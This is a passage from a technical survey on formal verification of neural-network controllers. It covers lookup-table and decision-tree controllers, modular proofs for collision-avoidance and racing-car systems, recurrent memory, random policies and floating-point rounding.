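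The most impressive result is for docking, the ARCH benchmark on which no competition tool has produced a proof or a counterexample. The requirement is a speed limit that becomes stricter as the spacecraft approaches the dock. Kresse and colleagues trained three new controllers and proved that each keeps the spacecraft within the limit until it docks. Their proofs start from a larger set of states than the competition uses and cover more than 850 steps, compared with 40 in the competition. The new controllers score 2.99 to 3.07 points on average, close to the 3.10 of the competition's network. The proofs do not apply to that network, but they suggest that a team free to choose its controller could have had a proof with little loss in performance.

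One docking controller was already safe and needed no changes. Another had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but needed changes in five cells before the proof succeeded. The third was safe in only 76% of runs from the starting region. Its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the partition, but the patch almost doubles the hardware because it needs about 6,400 lookup tables on the chip, nearly as many as the original controller.

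The third task uses the equations of motion from the ARCH obstacle task. The car had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. Some of the 39 repaired cells lie in regions that the simulated runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller was dangerous there or the boxes were too loose.

### The number of inputs

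With few inputs, a finite partition makes exhaustive testing possible, which circuit engineers had to give up for all but the smallest circuits. Running the controller once in every cell proves any property of the controller alone. Kresse and Lampert's chip computes 100 million actions per second. At that rate, and with 64 levels for each measurement, covering every cell would take:

| Measurements | Cells | Time |
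|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 0.04 milliseconds |
| 4 | 16.8 million | 0.2 seconds |
| 6 | 69 billion | 11 minutes |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 33 days |
| 11 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 23,000 years |

Hopper, the smallest of the five MuJoCo tasks, has 11 measurements. Humanoid has 376, which gives about 10⁶⁷⁹ cells.

A closed-loop verifier can do better than the table suggests because it visits only the cells the plant can reach. This is how ReachECO handled a partition of 689 million cells. But the reachable region also tends to spread over more cells as the number of state variables grows, and each box can split into more pieces at every step.

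So far, researchers have verified these controllers in closed loop on tasks with two to four state variables, but the strongest evidence that the controllers perform as well as ordinary networks comes from tasks with many more. Docking is the exception, as it has both a proof and a good reward. Kresse and Lampert report no safety proofs for the MuJoCo tasks, and Kresse and colleagues call higher dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

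A logic solver might make it unnecessary to list the cells. A controller made of lookup tables is a logic circuit, so the solver could check directly whether any input produces a forbidden bit count. Kresse and Lampert cite work in which such circuits looked promising for formal verification. This check is also NP-complete in general, but the sparse connections may make it easier in practice.

### Decision trees

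A decision tree is a piecewise-constant controller with cells of different sizes. It applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the gap is below 40 metres, and each result leads to another test or to an action. If each test uses a single measurement, the states that reach a given endpoint form a box. A tree with 1,000 endpoints has 1,000 boxes, whether there are 4 measurements or 376. This avoids the exponential growth in cells that a regular grid has as measurements are added, provided that a small tree can control the system adequately.

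Ordinary gradient training does not work on the yes/no questions in a decision tree, so one approach is to train a network first and then fit a tree that imitates it. Engineers then verify and install the tree instead of the network. Kresse and Lampert report that a 2018 method of this kind, by Bastani and colleagues, scales at least to HalfCheetah. Other researchers have trained trees directly, but Kresse and Lampert consider it unclear whether this works for continuous control with many measurements.

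### Low-precision networks

Quantised networks keep the usual layers but store their numbers with few bits, often eight and sometimes only one. Kuper and colleagues recommended them in 2018. The 2- and 3-bit networks in the MuJoCo comparison show that low precision can have little effect on performance, at least on some control tasks, but it is less clear whether it helps with verification.

Many verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Lechner (2022), in *Learning Verifiable Representations*, shows that ignoring the rounding in a quantised network can lead to wrong conclusions about its safety, so a proof about the exact version may not hold for the version on the chip. A designer also cannot rely on a few extra bits to make the network safer, because robustness can fall when the number of bits increases.

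A verifier can model every rounding step exactly, but this makes the problem harder in theory. Rounding adds small jumps throughout the calculation, so fixing which neurons are on no longer leaves a linear program. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is written in a logic about individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most experts believe it also contains much harder problems. Like NP-completeness, this result concerns only the worst case.

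The usual bounding methods also work poorly on binarised networks, whose weights or activations are only −1 or +1. Their activation function jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. If a neuron's sum can have either sign, the tightest convex relaxation allows the full output range, from −1 to +1, when the sum is zero. Splitting the neuron into two cases describes it exactly, as with a ReLU, but a verifier may need more splits before its bounds become useful.

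Making a network fully binary may also reduce its accuracy. VNN-COMP includes three binarised networks that recognise German traffic signs. Ladner and colleagues report accuracies of 96.5% and 95.3% for the two that keep some real-valued parameters and 81.5% for the fully binary one, although that network also takes smaller images.

The controllers that ReachECO handles are easier to verify mainly because their inputs are coarse, which leaves a finite number of cells for the verifier to consider. Using fewer bits for the weights does not reduce that number. A designer who wants easier verification should therefore start by asking how precisely the controller needs to read its sensors.

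## Modularity: splitting a controller into parts that can be proved separately

Repairing one cell of a piecewise-constant controller doesn't change the others. The goal of modularity is the same independence between larger parts.

### What a modular proof needs

A modular proof needs parts with clear boundaries, an interface specification for each part, and a rule for combining the separate proofs into a proof about the whole system. The specification states what the part may assume about the rest of the system and what it must guarantee in return. Computer scientists call this approach assume-guarantee reasoning.

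When parts run one after another, the rule is simple: whatever one part guarantees must satisfy the assumption of the next. A closed loop is harder, because each part's actions determine the states that the other parts will face later. The usual solution is to choose a set S of states that contains every starting state and no failure, and then to prove for each part that

if the state is in S when the part acts, the next state is also in S

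The loop then never leaves S, whichever part acts at each step. S is hard to find because a set that is too large includes states from which no action is safe, while the controller leaves a set that is too small.

In *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, Attala (2023) uses an existing robot controller as the specification for the neural network that replaces it. The network's outputs may differ from the old controller's by at most a fixed amount ε. Attala demonstrates the method on a Segway robot. The method requires an existing controller that has no memory, and a network that has to stay this close to the old controller can't improve on it much.

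### Splitting by case: ACAS Xu and VerticalCAS

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is the best-known controller made of several networks. It has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time τ until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the designers picked nine values of τ and trained a separate network for each combination of a τ value and one of the five possible previous advisories, which gave 45 networks. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores each advisory, and the aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

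Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. A question about one previous advisory and one value of τ therefore involves 300 neurons, while the whole family has 13,500. This smaller size is the main reason to expect easier proofs, but how much it helps is unknown. Kuper and colleagues give no timings, and a fair test would compare the family with a single large network that performs equally well.

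In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two simplified open-source systems of this type. VerticalCAS, which tells a pilot to climb or descend, has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. HorizontalCAS, which gives turn advisories, has 40 networks. They split VerticalCAS because smaller networks run faster.

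Their proof separates the networks from the physics. For VerticalCAS, they divided the states into 653,600 cells and used a verifier to find which advisories each network could give somewhere in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries but only 5.5 hours of processor time. The results form a table, and the rest of the proof uses only this table and the equations of motion. It computes the set of cells that the aircraft can reach, second by second, until the set stops changing.

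The table works as an interface specification, so Julian and Kochenderfer could vary their assumptions about the pilot without analysing the networks again. They proved that if the other aircraft flies level, the two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The proof holds when the pilot's acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. It fails at 6, though possibly only because the bounds are loose.

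### The boundaries between networks

Splitting a controller creates boundaries at which its behaviour can jump. HorizontalCAS has networks for τ = 60 and τ = 40 seconds but none in between, and it rounds τ down. When τ falls from 60 to 59 seconds, the system switches to a network trained for an encounter 19 seconds closer, and training does not require the two networks to agree.

A verifier also has to track which network is active, and this depends on the previous network's output. If a box of states could lead to two different advisories, the verifier has to continue with two networks. In the 2026 ARCH competition, CROWN-Reach checked at each step that only one advisory was possible. CORA and JuliaReach do not normally support several controllers, and Sasaki and colleagues report that both teams therefore wrote special algorithms for VerticalCAS.

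The tools then needed less than 0.4 seconds for each problem. But each problem covers only ten seconds of flight, a 4-foot range of relative heights and a single climb rate. The tools also fix how hard the pilot accelerates, although the original requirement allows several choices. For two of the four climb rates, even a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration comes too close to the other aircraft.

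Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu starts from collisions and works backwards, so it has to handle switching between networks in reverse. At each step, any of five networks could have been active one second earlier, so ten steps allow almost ten million sequences in principle. Most can be ruled out quickly, because the earlier network must have given the advisory that the aircraft followed. Bak and Tran divided the possible collisions into about 1.3 million groups and usually found a real collision in under a minute.

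In one of these collisions, the aircraft is already moving out of the other's path when the system turns it back. In another, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact. Bak and Tran suspect the cause is an input angle that jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. They do not attribute any of the collisions to switching between networks, so their result is not evidence that the split made ACAS Xu unsafe.

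VerticalCAS has a clearer interface failure when the pilot reacts late. Julian and Kochenderfer generated the training data from a model in which the pilot starts to follow each advisory immediately. With a three-second delay, the aircraft may still be climbing after an advisory to descend. It can then pass the other aircraft's altitude, at which point the advisory reverses. Repeated reversals make near mid-air collisions possible, even though each advisory would make sense if the pilot had followed the previous one. Adding a rule outside the networks that blocks a second reversal restores the proof. A single large network trained on the same data could fail in the same way, so the cause is the assumption about the pilot, not the number of networks.

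### One specification for all the networks

Teuber and colleagues give a fully modular proof for part of VerticalCAS. Their set S and the list of advisories allowed in each state come from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues, who proved that any controller choosing only allowed advisories stays in S. Each network can therefore be checked separately against the same rules. They checked eight networks for encounters with an aircraft in level flight:

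| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
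| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

Listing every region with a counterexample took most of the time spent on the unsafe networks. Finding the first counterexample took between two minutes and an hour and a half. In one case, the network issues an advisory to descend just after the pilot has received one to climb, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

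The results show engineers which networks to repair. If they retrain the six unsafe ones, the two existing proofs remain valid, because they depend only on the shared rules, not on the other networks. With one large network, any retraining would invalidate the whole proof.

The drawback of this independence is that each network must be safe from every state in S, including states into which the other networks would never bring the aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer only had to consider states that the aircraft can reach from the edge of the system's range. This may be one reason their proof succeeded and most of these networks failed, but the networks also differ in size, and the two studies make different assumptions about the pilot.

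Precise rules can also be complicated. The specification for VerticalCAS contains up to 112 basic conditions, many of them nonlinear. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions in a standard form, and a simple conversion to that form could produce 39 trillion separate queries. Teuber and colleagues developed a method that needs about 19,000.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) addresses the case where nobody has written down such rules. It searches a network's input space for regions in which Reluplex can prove that the network always gives a certain advisory, or never does. Each region and its proved behaviour form a contract. A model checker, a tool that explores the possible states of a system, can then use the contracts in place of the network.

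### Splitting by task: a car on a racetrack

Engineers can also divide a controller by the stages of its task. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues did this in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021) for a simulated small racing car that must get around a track without hitting the walls. Errors in a computed reachable set grow over time, so a proof for a whole lap was infeasible. They built their tracks from five kinds of segments: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees.

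They trained one network for each angle of turn. A mirror image of the right-turn controller handles left turns, and the 90-degree controller also handles straight segments. The reward encouraged the car to return to the middle of the track after most turns, so that it would be well positioned for the next segment.

Each segment needs a starting region and a finishing region, which a program proposes. It simulates many drives, records which starts lead to a crash and where the other drives end, then finds the smallest boxes consistent with the records. A verifier has to check these boxes because simulation can miss a bad start. The team repeated the procedure three or four times with different rewards before the proof succeeded.

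The proof requires three conditions:

1. The car begins in the starting region of some segment.
2. From anywhere in a segment's starting region, it reaches the finishing region without touching a wall.
3. Every state in a finishing region is also in the starting region of whichever segment comes next.

The car therefore completes the first segment safely, enters the second in a permitted state, completes that one, and so on. The same set of proofs covers any number of segments in any order, including the almost ten million ways to arrange ten segments.

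The third condition is easy to check with linear programs, but it makes the interface very restrictive. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the proposed starting region is 8 centimetres across and 24 centimetres long, and the car must point within about a quarter of a degree of the track's direction.

A straight segment can have any length above a minimum, so it needs a second argument of the same kind. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the car reaches a range of sideways positions and angles, and that it keeps returning to this range as it moves forward. The proof for a longer straight repeats the second step.

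### The cost of the handover

Ivanov and colleagues tested two versions of the car. In one, the controller receives the car's exact position and current segment. In the other, it receives only 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner, and additional networks predict the segment. These predictions can be wrong because the scanner has a range of 5 metres and a distant sharp turn looks like a straight.

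The proof for each segment has to allow for wrong guesses, so it must cover the networks that make them and every controller those networks might select. The proof can therefore be split by track segment but not by network. With exact information, the proof for a right turn also covers the left turn by symmetry, but the guessing networks are not symmetric, so each direction needs its own proof.

Timing makes the handover harder. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and at 2.4 metres per second the car can travel 24 centimetres into a new segment before the controller reacts. The starting region has to be longer to allow for this. The effect on the proofs for the turns was large:

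| Version | Runs per turn | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position and segment | 24 | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Laser scanner, ignoring the delay | 20 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Laser scanner, including the delay | 1,000 | 6 to 12 hours |

With the laser scanner, the four turns took a total of about 200 hours of computing without the delay and 36,500 hours with it. The 36,500 hours come to about 19 days on the team's 80-core machine, with one run per core. An extra quarter of a metre at the boundary therefore made the proof take about 175 times as much computing time.

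The verifier spent only about 5% of its time in these runs on the networks, so simpler networks alone would have saved little time. Much of the difficulty came from the walls. When a laser beam might hit either of two walls, the verifier has to consider both cases, so some runs split into more than 70 branches.

For comparison, the team trained single networks to drive a whole track, with up to 128 neurons per layer when given exact information and up to 256 when using the scanner. None completed a lap safely, while training the separate controllers was fast and stable. This is good evidence that the split made learning easier, although Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked. We can't tell from this experiment how much the split shortened the proof, because there was no working single network to verify.

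### Longer tasks and uncertain outcomes

Later researchers applied assume-guarantee reasoning to systems with random disturbances, where a part can be guaranteed to succeed only with some probability. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) give each part entry and exit conditions, and require it to reach the exit conditions with at least a stated probability whenever the entry conditions hold. They use a model of the whole task to calculate what each part must achieve for the system to meet an overall target, such as a 95% chance of success. Engineers can train and test the parts independently.

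The probabilities multiply, so each part of a long task must be very reliable. If ten parts run in sequence and each succeeds with probability 98%, the overall guarantee is only 82%. To guarantee 95%, each part needs about 99.5%. Loose estimates for the parts lower the overall guarantee just as poor performance does, because the losses accumulate.

In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and Verma (2023) train a network for each part together with a certificate, a function from which a verifier can derive a lower bound on the probability of success. They also prove a tighter bound than earlier work obtained from such certificates, which matters most when a task has many parts.

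Two other methods combine controllers that engineers have already trained so that a robot can, for example, visit several places in a certain order and avoid others. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) does this for plants described by linear equations. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) extends the idea to plants with random behaviour, provided that a simulator is available. If no existing controller starts reliably from where another one finishes, the task needs a new controller.

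### Splitting a trained network

In all these designs, an engineer chose the boundaries before training. Dividing a single network after training, for instance by cutting the cruise controller after its third layer and proving something about each half, will probably fail for three main reasons.

The most basic problem is that the hidden layers have no specification. The verifier would have to find one for the 20 numbers at the cut, and a separate range for each number is often too loose.

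The network may also not divide naturally into parts, since each neuron after the cut takes all 20 numbers as input. Information such as "the gap is short" may be spread over many neurons, each of which may also carry other information.

Finally, the parts do not stay fixed when engineers improve the network. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls this problem entanglement and sums it up as "changing anything changes everything". If one input to a learned system changes, retraining can alter the weights on all the others. The paper describes whole machine-learning systems, but the same applies to neurons trained together in one network.

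Entanglement matters after retraining, when every interface inside the network may have changed. VerticalCAS avoids this problem by using separate networks. Entanglement does not make the first proof harder, because the weights stay fixed during verification.

The lack of a specification is not always fatal, because someone can look for one afterwards. The small network used earlier to explain relaxation has A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(x − 0.5) and y = A − 2B, with x between −1 and 1. Two statements about its hidden layer are always true:

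B ≥ 0

B ≥ A − 0.5

Adding them gives 2B ≥ A − 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5, which is the exact maximum. With this interface, the second half of the proof takes one line and needs no case splits.

But the verifier still has to prove the second statement about the first half of the network. Relaxing the two neurons separately gives only B ≥ A − 0.75, so the verifier has to split on whether A is on or off, as it did in the direct proof. The interface would save time only if engineers wanted to prove many properties and could use the same interface for all of them.

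Gopinath and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, search for interfaces automatically. Their layer properties are patterns of on and off neurons in a hidden layer that imply a particular output. A verifier can then prove separately that a set of inputs produces the pattern and that the pattern leads to the output. They tested the method on digit classifiers and ACAS Xu networks and reported simpler proofs among its benefits. This is the most direct evidence that dividing a trained network can help a verifier. The method is limited because each pattern covers only the inputs that produce it. The first layer of the cruise controller alone could have up to 1,351 patterns when three inputs vary.

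Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, divide trained image classifiers differently, into one module per class. They could reuse a module in a new classifier or replace it without retraining the rest, and accuracy stayed about the same. This shows that a trained network can have usable parts even if nobody planned them, but they did not measure how long proofs take. Dividing a network by class also looks unpromising for many proofs. To show that a network always prefers one advisory to another, a verifier has to compare their scores on the same input, and these modules would put the two scores in different parts.

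A more direct approach is to train the network to have separate parts. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary trained networks do not divide cleanly into groups. Training with a penalty on connections between groups produced networks with more independent parts. They wanted to make networks easier to understand and did not measure proof times.

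Such training could in principle shorten proofs considerably. Suppose a network has 20 unstable neurons in two groups of ten that don't interact, and its output is the sum of one number from each group. A verifier that treats the groups separately considers at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 cases, compared with about a million for the whole network. If the groups share no inputs, adding their separate maximums gives the exact maximum of the output.

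In a controller, however, both groups will often need the same measurements. The sum of the separate maximums may then be too high, because one group may reach its maximum at a short gap and the other at a long one. The verifier would have to split the range of gaps or analyse the groups together, which reduces the saving. The lookup-table controllers that Kresse and Lampert proposed in 2026 limit such sharing by design.

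## Side effects: memory, randomness and computer arithmetic

An interface specification covers only what passes through the interface. If a controller's command also depends on something else, a proof based on the declared inputs may not hold in use. This extra dependency is often a global variable in ordinary software, while in a neural controller it can be hidden state from earlier steps, a random number or rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The ARCH cruise controller has no memory and uses no random numbers, but rounding affects every controller that computes with floating-point numbers.

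### Memory

Some controllers need memory because their sensors miss relevant information. If the cruise controller measured only the distance to the lead car, a reading of 60 metres would not show whether the gap was opening or closing. A recurrent network handles this by storing a list of numbers, called the hidden state. At every sample it uses the hidden state and the new measurements to choose a command, then updates the hidden state.

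The hidden state can hold a lot of information. With 64 hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers, Freedman's measure Ob is 64 × 32 = 2,048, compared with about 15 for his printing procedure. An engineer can expose the hidden state by treating the old state as an extra input and the new state as an extra output, much as scan design exposes stored bits. A single step is then an ordinary feedforward network.

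That is enough for a tester, but a verifier also needs to know which hidden states can occur. Take a controller with one hidden unit h, which starts at 0 and changes at every step to

h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x)

where the measurement x lies between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that h never exceeds 2.5. If the verifier allows any value of h, the proof fails, because h = 10 leads to a next value of at least 5. In reality h never gets anywhere near 10.

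One remedy is unrolling, in which the verifier makes one copy of the network for each time step and connects the hidden outputs of each copy to the hidden inputs of the next, starting from the known initial state. In the example, h is at most 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. The proof covers as many steps as there are copies. For 50 steps of a network with 64 hidden units, the copies contain 3,200 hidden units, any of which may be unstable.

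The other remedy is to find an invariant, a set of hidden states that includes the initial one and that the controller can never leave. Here 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 works, because if h is at most 2, the next value is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Checking this single step proves the property for every time step. The range 0 ≤ h ≤ 1.5 does not work, since the next value could be 1.75. The set S in a modular proof is also an invariant, but over the states of the plant.

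Invariants are much harder to find when there are 64 hidden units and each takes input from all the others. If half of a unit's recurrent weights are 0.5 and the other half are −0.5, interval bounds can grow about 16-fold at every step, even if the terms cancel and the true values stay small. According to Zhang and Xu (2026, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*), unrolling scales poorly with the number of steps, while invariant methods scale better but may give no answer because their approximation errors accumulate.

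To verify a closed loop, the verifier must analyse the network once per step even when the network has no memory, but memory adds to what it must carry from one step to the next. For the ordinary cruise controller, which has no memory, the verifier carries a set of values for six plant variables. With 64 hidden units, that set has 70 dimensions, and the verifier must also track how the hidden state relates to the plant. For example, a hidden state that reflects a shrinking gap can occur only if the gap has been shrinking.

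Zhang and Xu's own method avoids unrolling by describing the reachable states with hybrid zonotopes. A zonotope is a convex shape given by a centre and a list of directions in which points may move away from it. A hybrid zonotope adds on/off variables, so one description can cover many separate pieces. Each unstable neuron adds one on/off variable, four continuous variables and three equations. If the user limits the number of on/off variables, the method treats the neurons with the largest relaxation triangles exactly and relaxes the others. For a neuron with bounds l and u, the triangle's area is −lu/2.

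Zhang and Xu demonstrate the method on a model of two carts with springs and dampers. The controller is a recurrent network with eight hidden units, trained to imitate a conventional controller. A second recurrent network, with four hidden units, replaces the equations of motion. Over five time steps of 0.1 seconds each, the number of unstable neurons rises to nine, so there are at most 512 on/off combinations. The method computes the reachable sets exactly, but Zhang and Xu report no running times, and the example is far smaller than a controller with 64 hidden units. The result applies to real carts only to the extent that the second network imitates them accurately.

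Tool support for recurrent networks is also limited. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares more than a dozen methods and lists recurrent networks as supported by only two, one of which is α,β-CROWN. This may be an undercount, since NNV and PyRAT also accept recurrent networks, according to the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce.

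### Smaller memories and windows

Designers can often avoid a large hidden state. The only memory in ACAS Xu is the previous advisory, which has five possible values, so Ob is about 2.3. Each value has its own networks, so a verifier can check the five cases one by one. Checking every value of a 2,048-bit hidden state this way would be impossible.

Another option is to give a feedforward network a short window of past measurements. In the example with only a distance sensor, two readings are enough in principle. If the gap was 60 metres and is 59 metres a tenth of a second later, the cars are closing at 10 metres per second. Sensor errors are a reason to use a longer window, because if each reading can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the speed calculated from two readings can be wrong by 2 metres per second.

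A window is still memory, but it is easier to analyse than a learned hidden state. Each stored number is a measurement with a known meaning and range, and it moves along the window unchanged, so storing it requires no ReLU and no relaxation. Each measurement also leaves the window after a fixed number of steps, so errors in the verifier's bounds on the stored values cannot build up through the memory alone.

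A window of past readings adds inputs to the network. Five samples of three measurements make 15 inputs, and halving the range of each gives 32,768 boxes, compared with 8 for a single sample. Many of those boxes describe impossible histories, such as a gap that goes from 60 metres to 20 and back to 80 within 0.2 seconds, and the verifier needs the equations of motion to rule them out. A window also omits anything that happened before its first sample. For tasks that depend on the last few readings, a window is probably the better choice, but this conclusion rests on how verifiers work, not on an experiment comparing the two designs. The simplest solution is a sensor that measures the missing quantity directly, as with the ARCH controller's relative-speed input.

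### Randomness

Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, often produces a policy that chooses actions at random. For each state, the network gives a probability distribution, and the program draws an action from it. Randomness helps the controller try different actions during training. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) also mention uses after training, such as breaking symmetries and coping with incomplete information.

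A random controller is not observable in Freedman's sense, because the same measurements can lead to different commands. His repair would make the random number a declared input, and the verifier would have to prove the property for every value of it. This requirement is usually too strict. Suppose a cruise controller in an emergency draws its acceleration command from a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.5. Any command is possible, so no proof can rule out the car speeding up. The chance of a positive command is about 1 in 30,000 per decision, or about 1 in 630 over 50 decisions.

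The usual solution is to stop sampling actions after training. Soft Actor-Critic, a common training algorithm, samples actions from a normal distribution during training, but the deployed controller always takes the mean, which is the most likely action. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, put the part of the network that computes the standard deviation in a separate branch and discard it after training. The remaining network is deterministic, so ordinary verifiers can handle it. A proof about this network doesn't cover a version that still samples, for instance because it is still learning.

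Removing randomness can make a controller worse if the randomness was making up for missing information. For example, a robot may have to leave a corridor through a door at one end, with sensors that give the same readings everywhere. A deterministic controller without memory always moves in the same direction, so it never gets out if the door is at the other end. A controller that chooses its direction at random at each step eventually does. A deterministic controller would need memory to get out reliably, which brings back the problem of hidden states.

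If sampling stays, a verifier can still prove an upper limit on the probability of failure. Bacci and Parker consider controllers that choose among a finite number of actions at each step. Write P(s, k) for the probability of failing within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure, and 0 if s is safe and k = 0. Otherwise

P(s, k) = sum over actions a of π(a, s) × P(s′, k − 1)

where π(a, s) is the probability that the controller chooses a, and s′ is the state that a leads to. There are infinitely many states, so the method groups them into regions. For each region it computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of every action, then assumes the worst combination within those bounds. Bacci and Parker prove that the result is never below the true failure probability. The difficulty is that a neural network can assign very different probabilities to the same action within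 one region, which makes the bounds too loose to be useful. They therefore split such regions further.

The risk of failure accumulates with each decision, and a 0.1% chance per decision becomes about 5% over 50 decisions. If the chance per decision never falls below some fixed positive number, failure is certain in the long run, so there is no equivalent of a proof that a controller is safe forever.

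*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a method for verifying memoryless policies with any number of layers and neurons. It models only the states that the policy can reach, so the computation required depends on how many there are. The paper compares this with a model that includes only the most probable action in each state. That second model can miss failures that follow from less likely actions, so it is suitable only if the deployed controller always takes the most probable action.

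The term "probabilistic guarantee" can also refer to an estimate of how likely a policy is to choose an unsafe action when its inputs are uncertain. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that produce such estimates. The policy may be deterministic, in which case the probability comes from the inputs or from the verifier's sampling. Bacci and Parker's limit, by contrast, is proved and applies to a random controller.

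### Rounding

Most verifiers assume exact real numbers, but computers usually store the weights and intermediate results as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because the 1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

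In Freedman's terms, everything that determines the order of operations is a hidden input. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) list several such influences in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Software libraries may switch between algorithms for the same calculation or merge two layers to save time, and different libraries round the results of standard mathematical functions differently. ONNX, the usual file format for verification, does not record the order of operations, so even a verifier that models rounding can't determine from the file what the deployed program will do.

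Rounding can break properties that look obvious. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that its 32-bit version sometimes decreases. It returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. When the program adds 1 to 15.00000286, it rounds the sum up, which makes the denominator slightly too large.

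The deployed program can differ from the verified model in more than rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that engineers convert many networks to ONNX largely by hand and without checking the result. The deployed program also prepares the measurements, for example by rescaling them. If it passes the cruise controller a speed in kilometres per hour when the network expects metres per second, the error is far larger than any rounding error, and a proof about the network alone will not reveal it.

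### How much rounding matters

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how easily rounding invalidates proofs about three image classifiers. The proofs came from a program that makes no rounding errors of its own and guarantees that no change to an image up to a given distance alters the network's answer. Murray looked for pairs of images within that distance that the running network nevertheless classifies differently. He found some, but only for guarantees about extremely small distances:

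| Number format of the network | Distances at which proofs failed |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

At the distances researchers normally use to test these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, Murray's search found no nearby image that refuted a test image's certificate. The search could have missed some, but the result makes sense because most images pass the check with room to spare and the rounding errors are tiny. The 16-bit row shows that the room for error shrinks quickly when engineers store numbers less precisely to save memory.

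Manino and colleagues provide similar evidence. They took 208 problems for which verifiers had found counterexamples and ran the counterexamples on the same networks written in C. They reproduced a violation in all but two of the problems.

These results concern networks that were not designed to exploit rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that specially built networks can cause every verifier tested to give wrong results about how the deployed network behaves.

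For the cruise controller, rounding is unlikely to affect whether the car is safe. Each neuron after the first layer adds 20 products and a constant, and in 32-bit arithmetic the error is at most about 1.25 millionths of the sum of their absolute values. If the final command were off by 0.001 metres per second squared throughout the five seconds, the car would move by about a centimetre, ignoring how the network reacts. The margin in the ARCH scenario is about 15 metres. A controller that chooses between separate advisories is more sensitive to rounding, because a tiny error can change which advisory has the best score.

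### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray solves this by computing a separate limit on how far rounding can move the network's outputs and adding this allowance to the lead the proof requires. The original check requires the winning class to lead every other by more than Lε, where ε is the distance and L limits how fast the lead can change, and the new check requires a lead of more than Lε plus the allowance. This takes milliseconds per image and loses few proofs on all but one of the models. The same approach would work for a controller, by proving the closed loop safe for every command within the allowance.

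The method requires activation functions that add no rounding error of their own. Unlike sigmoid and tanh, ReLU meets this requirement, because it returns either its input or zero. This is another reason to prefer ReLU, besides its wider tool support.

The verifier also rounds in its own calculations, and rounding a bound the wrong way could lead to a false proof. PyRAT's developers say their tool allows for this. VNN-COMP checks counterexamples by running the network on the reported input, but proofs have no equally simple check.

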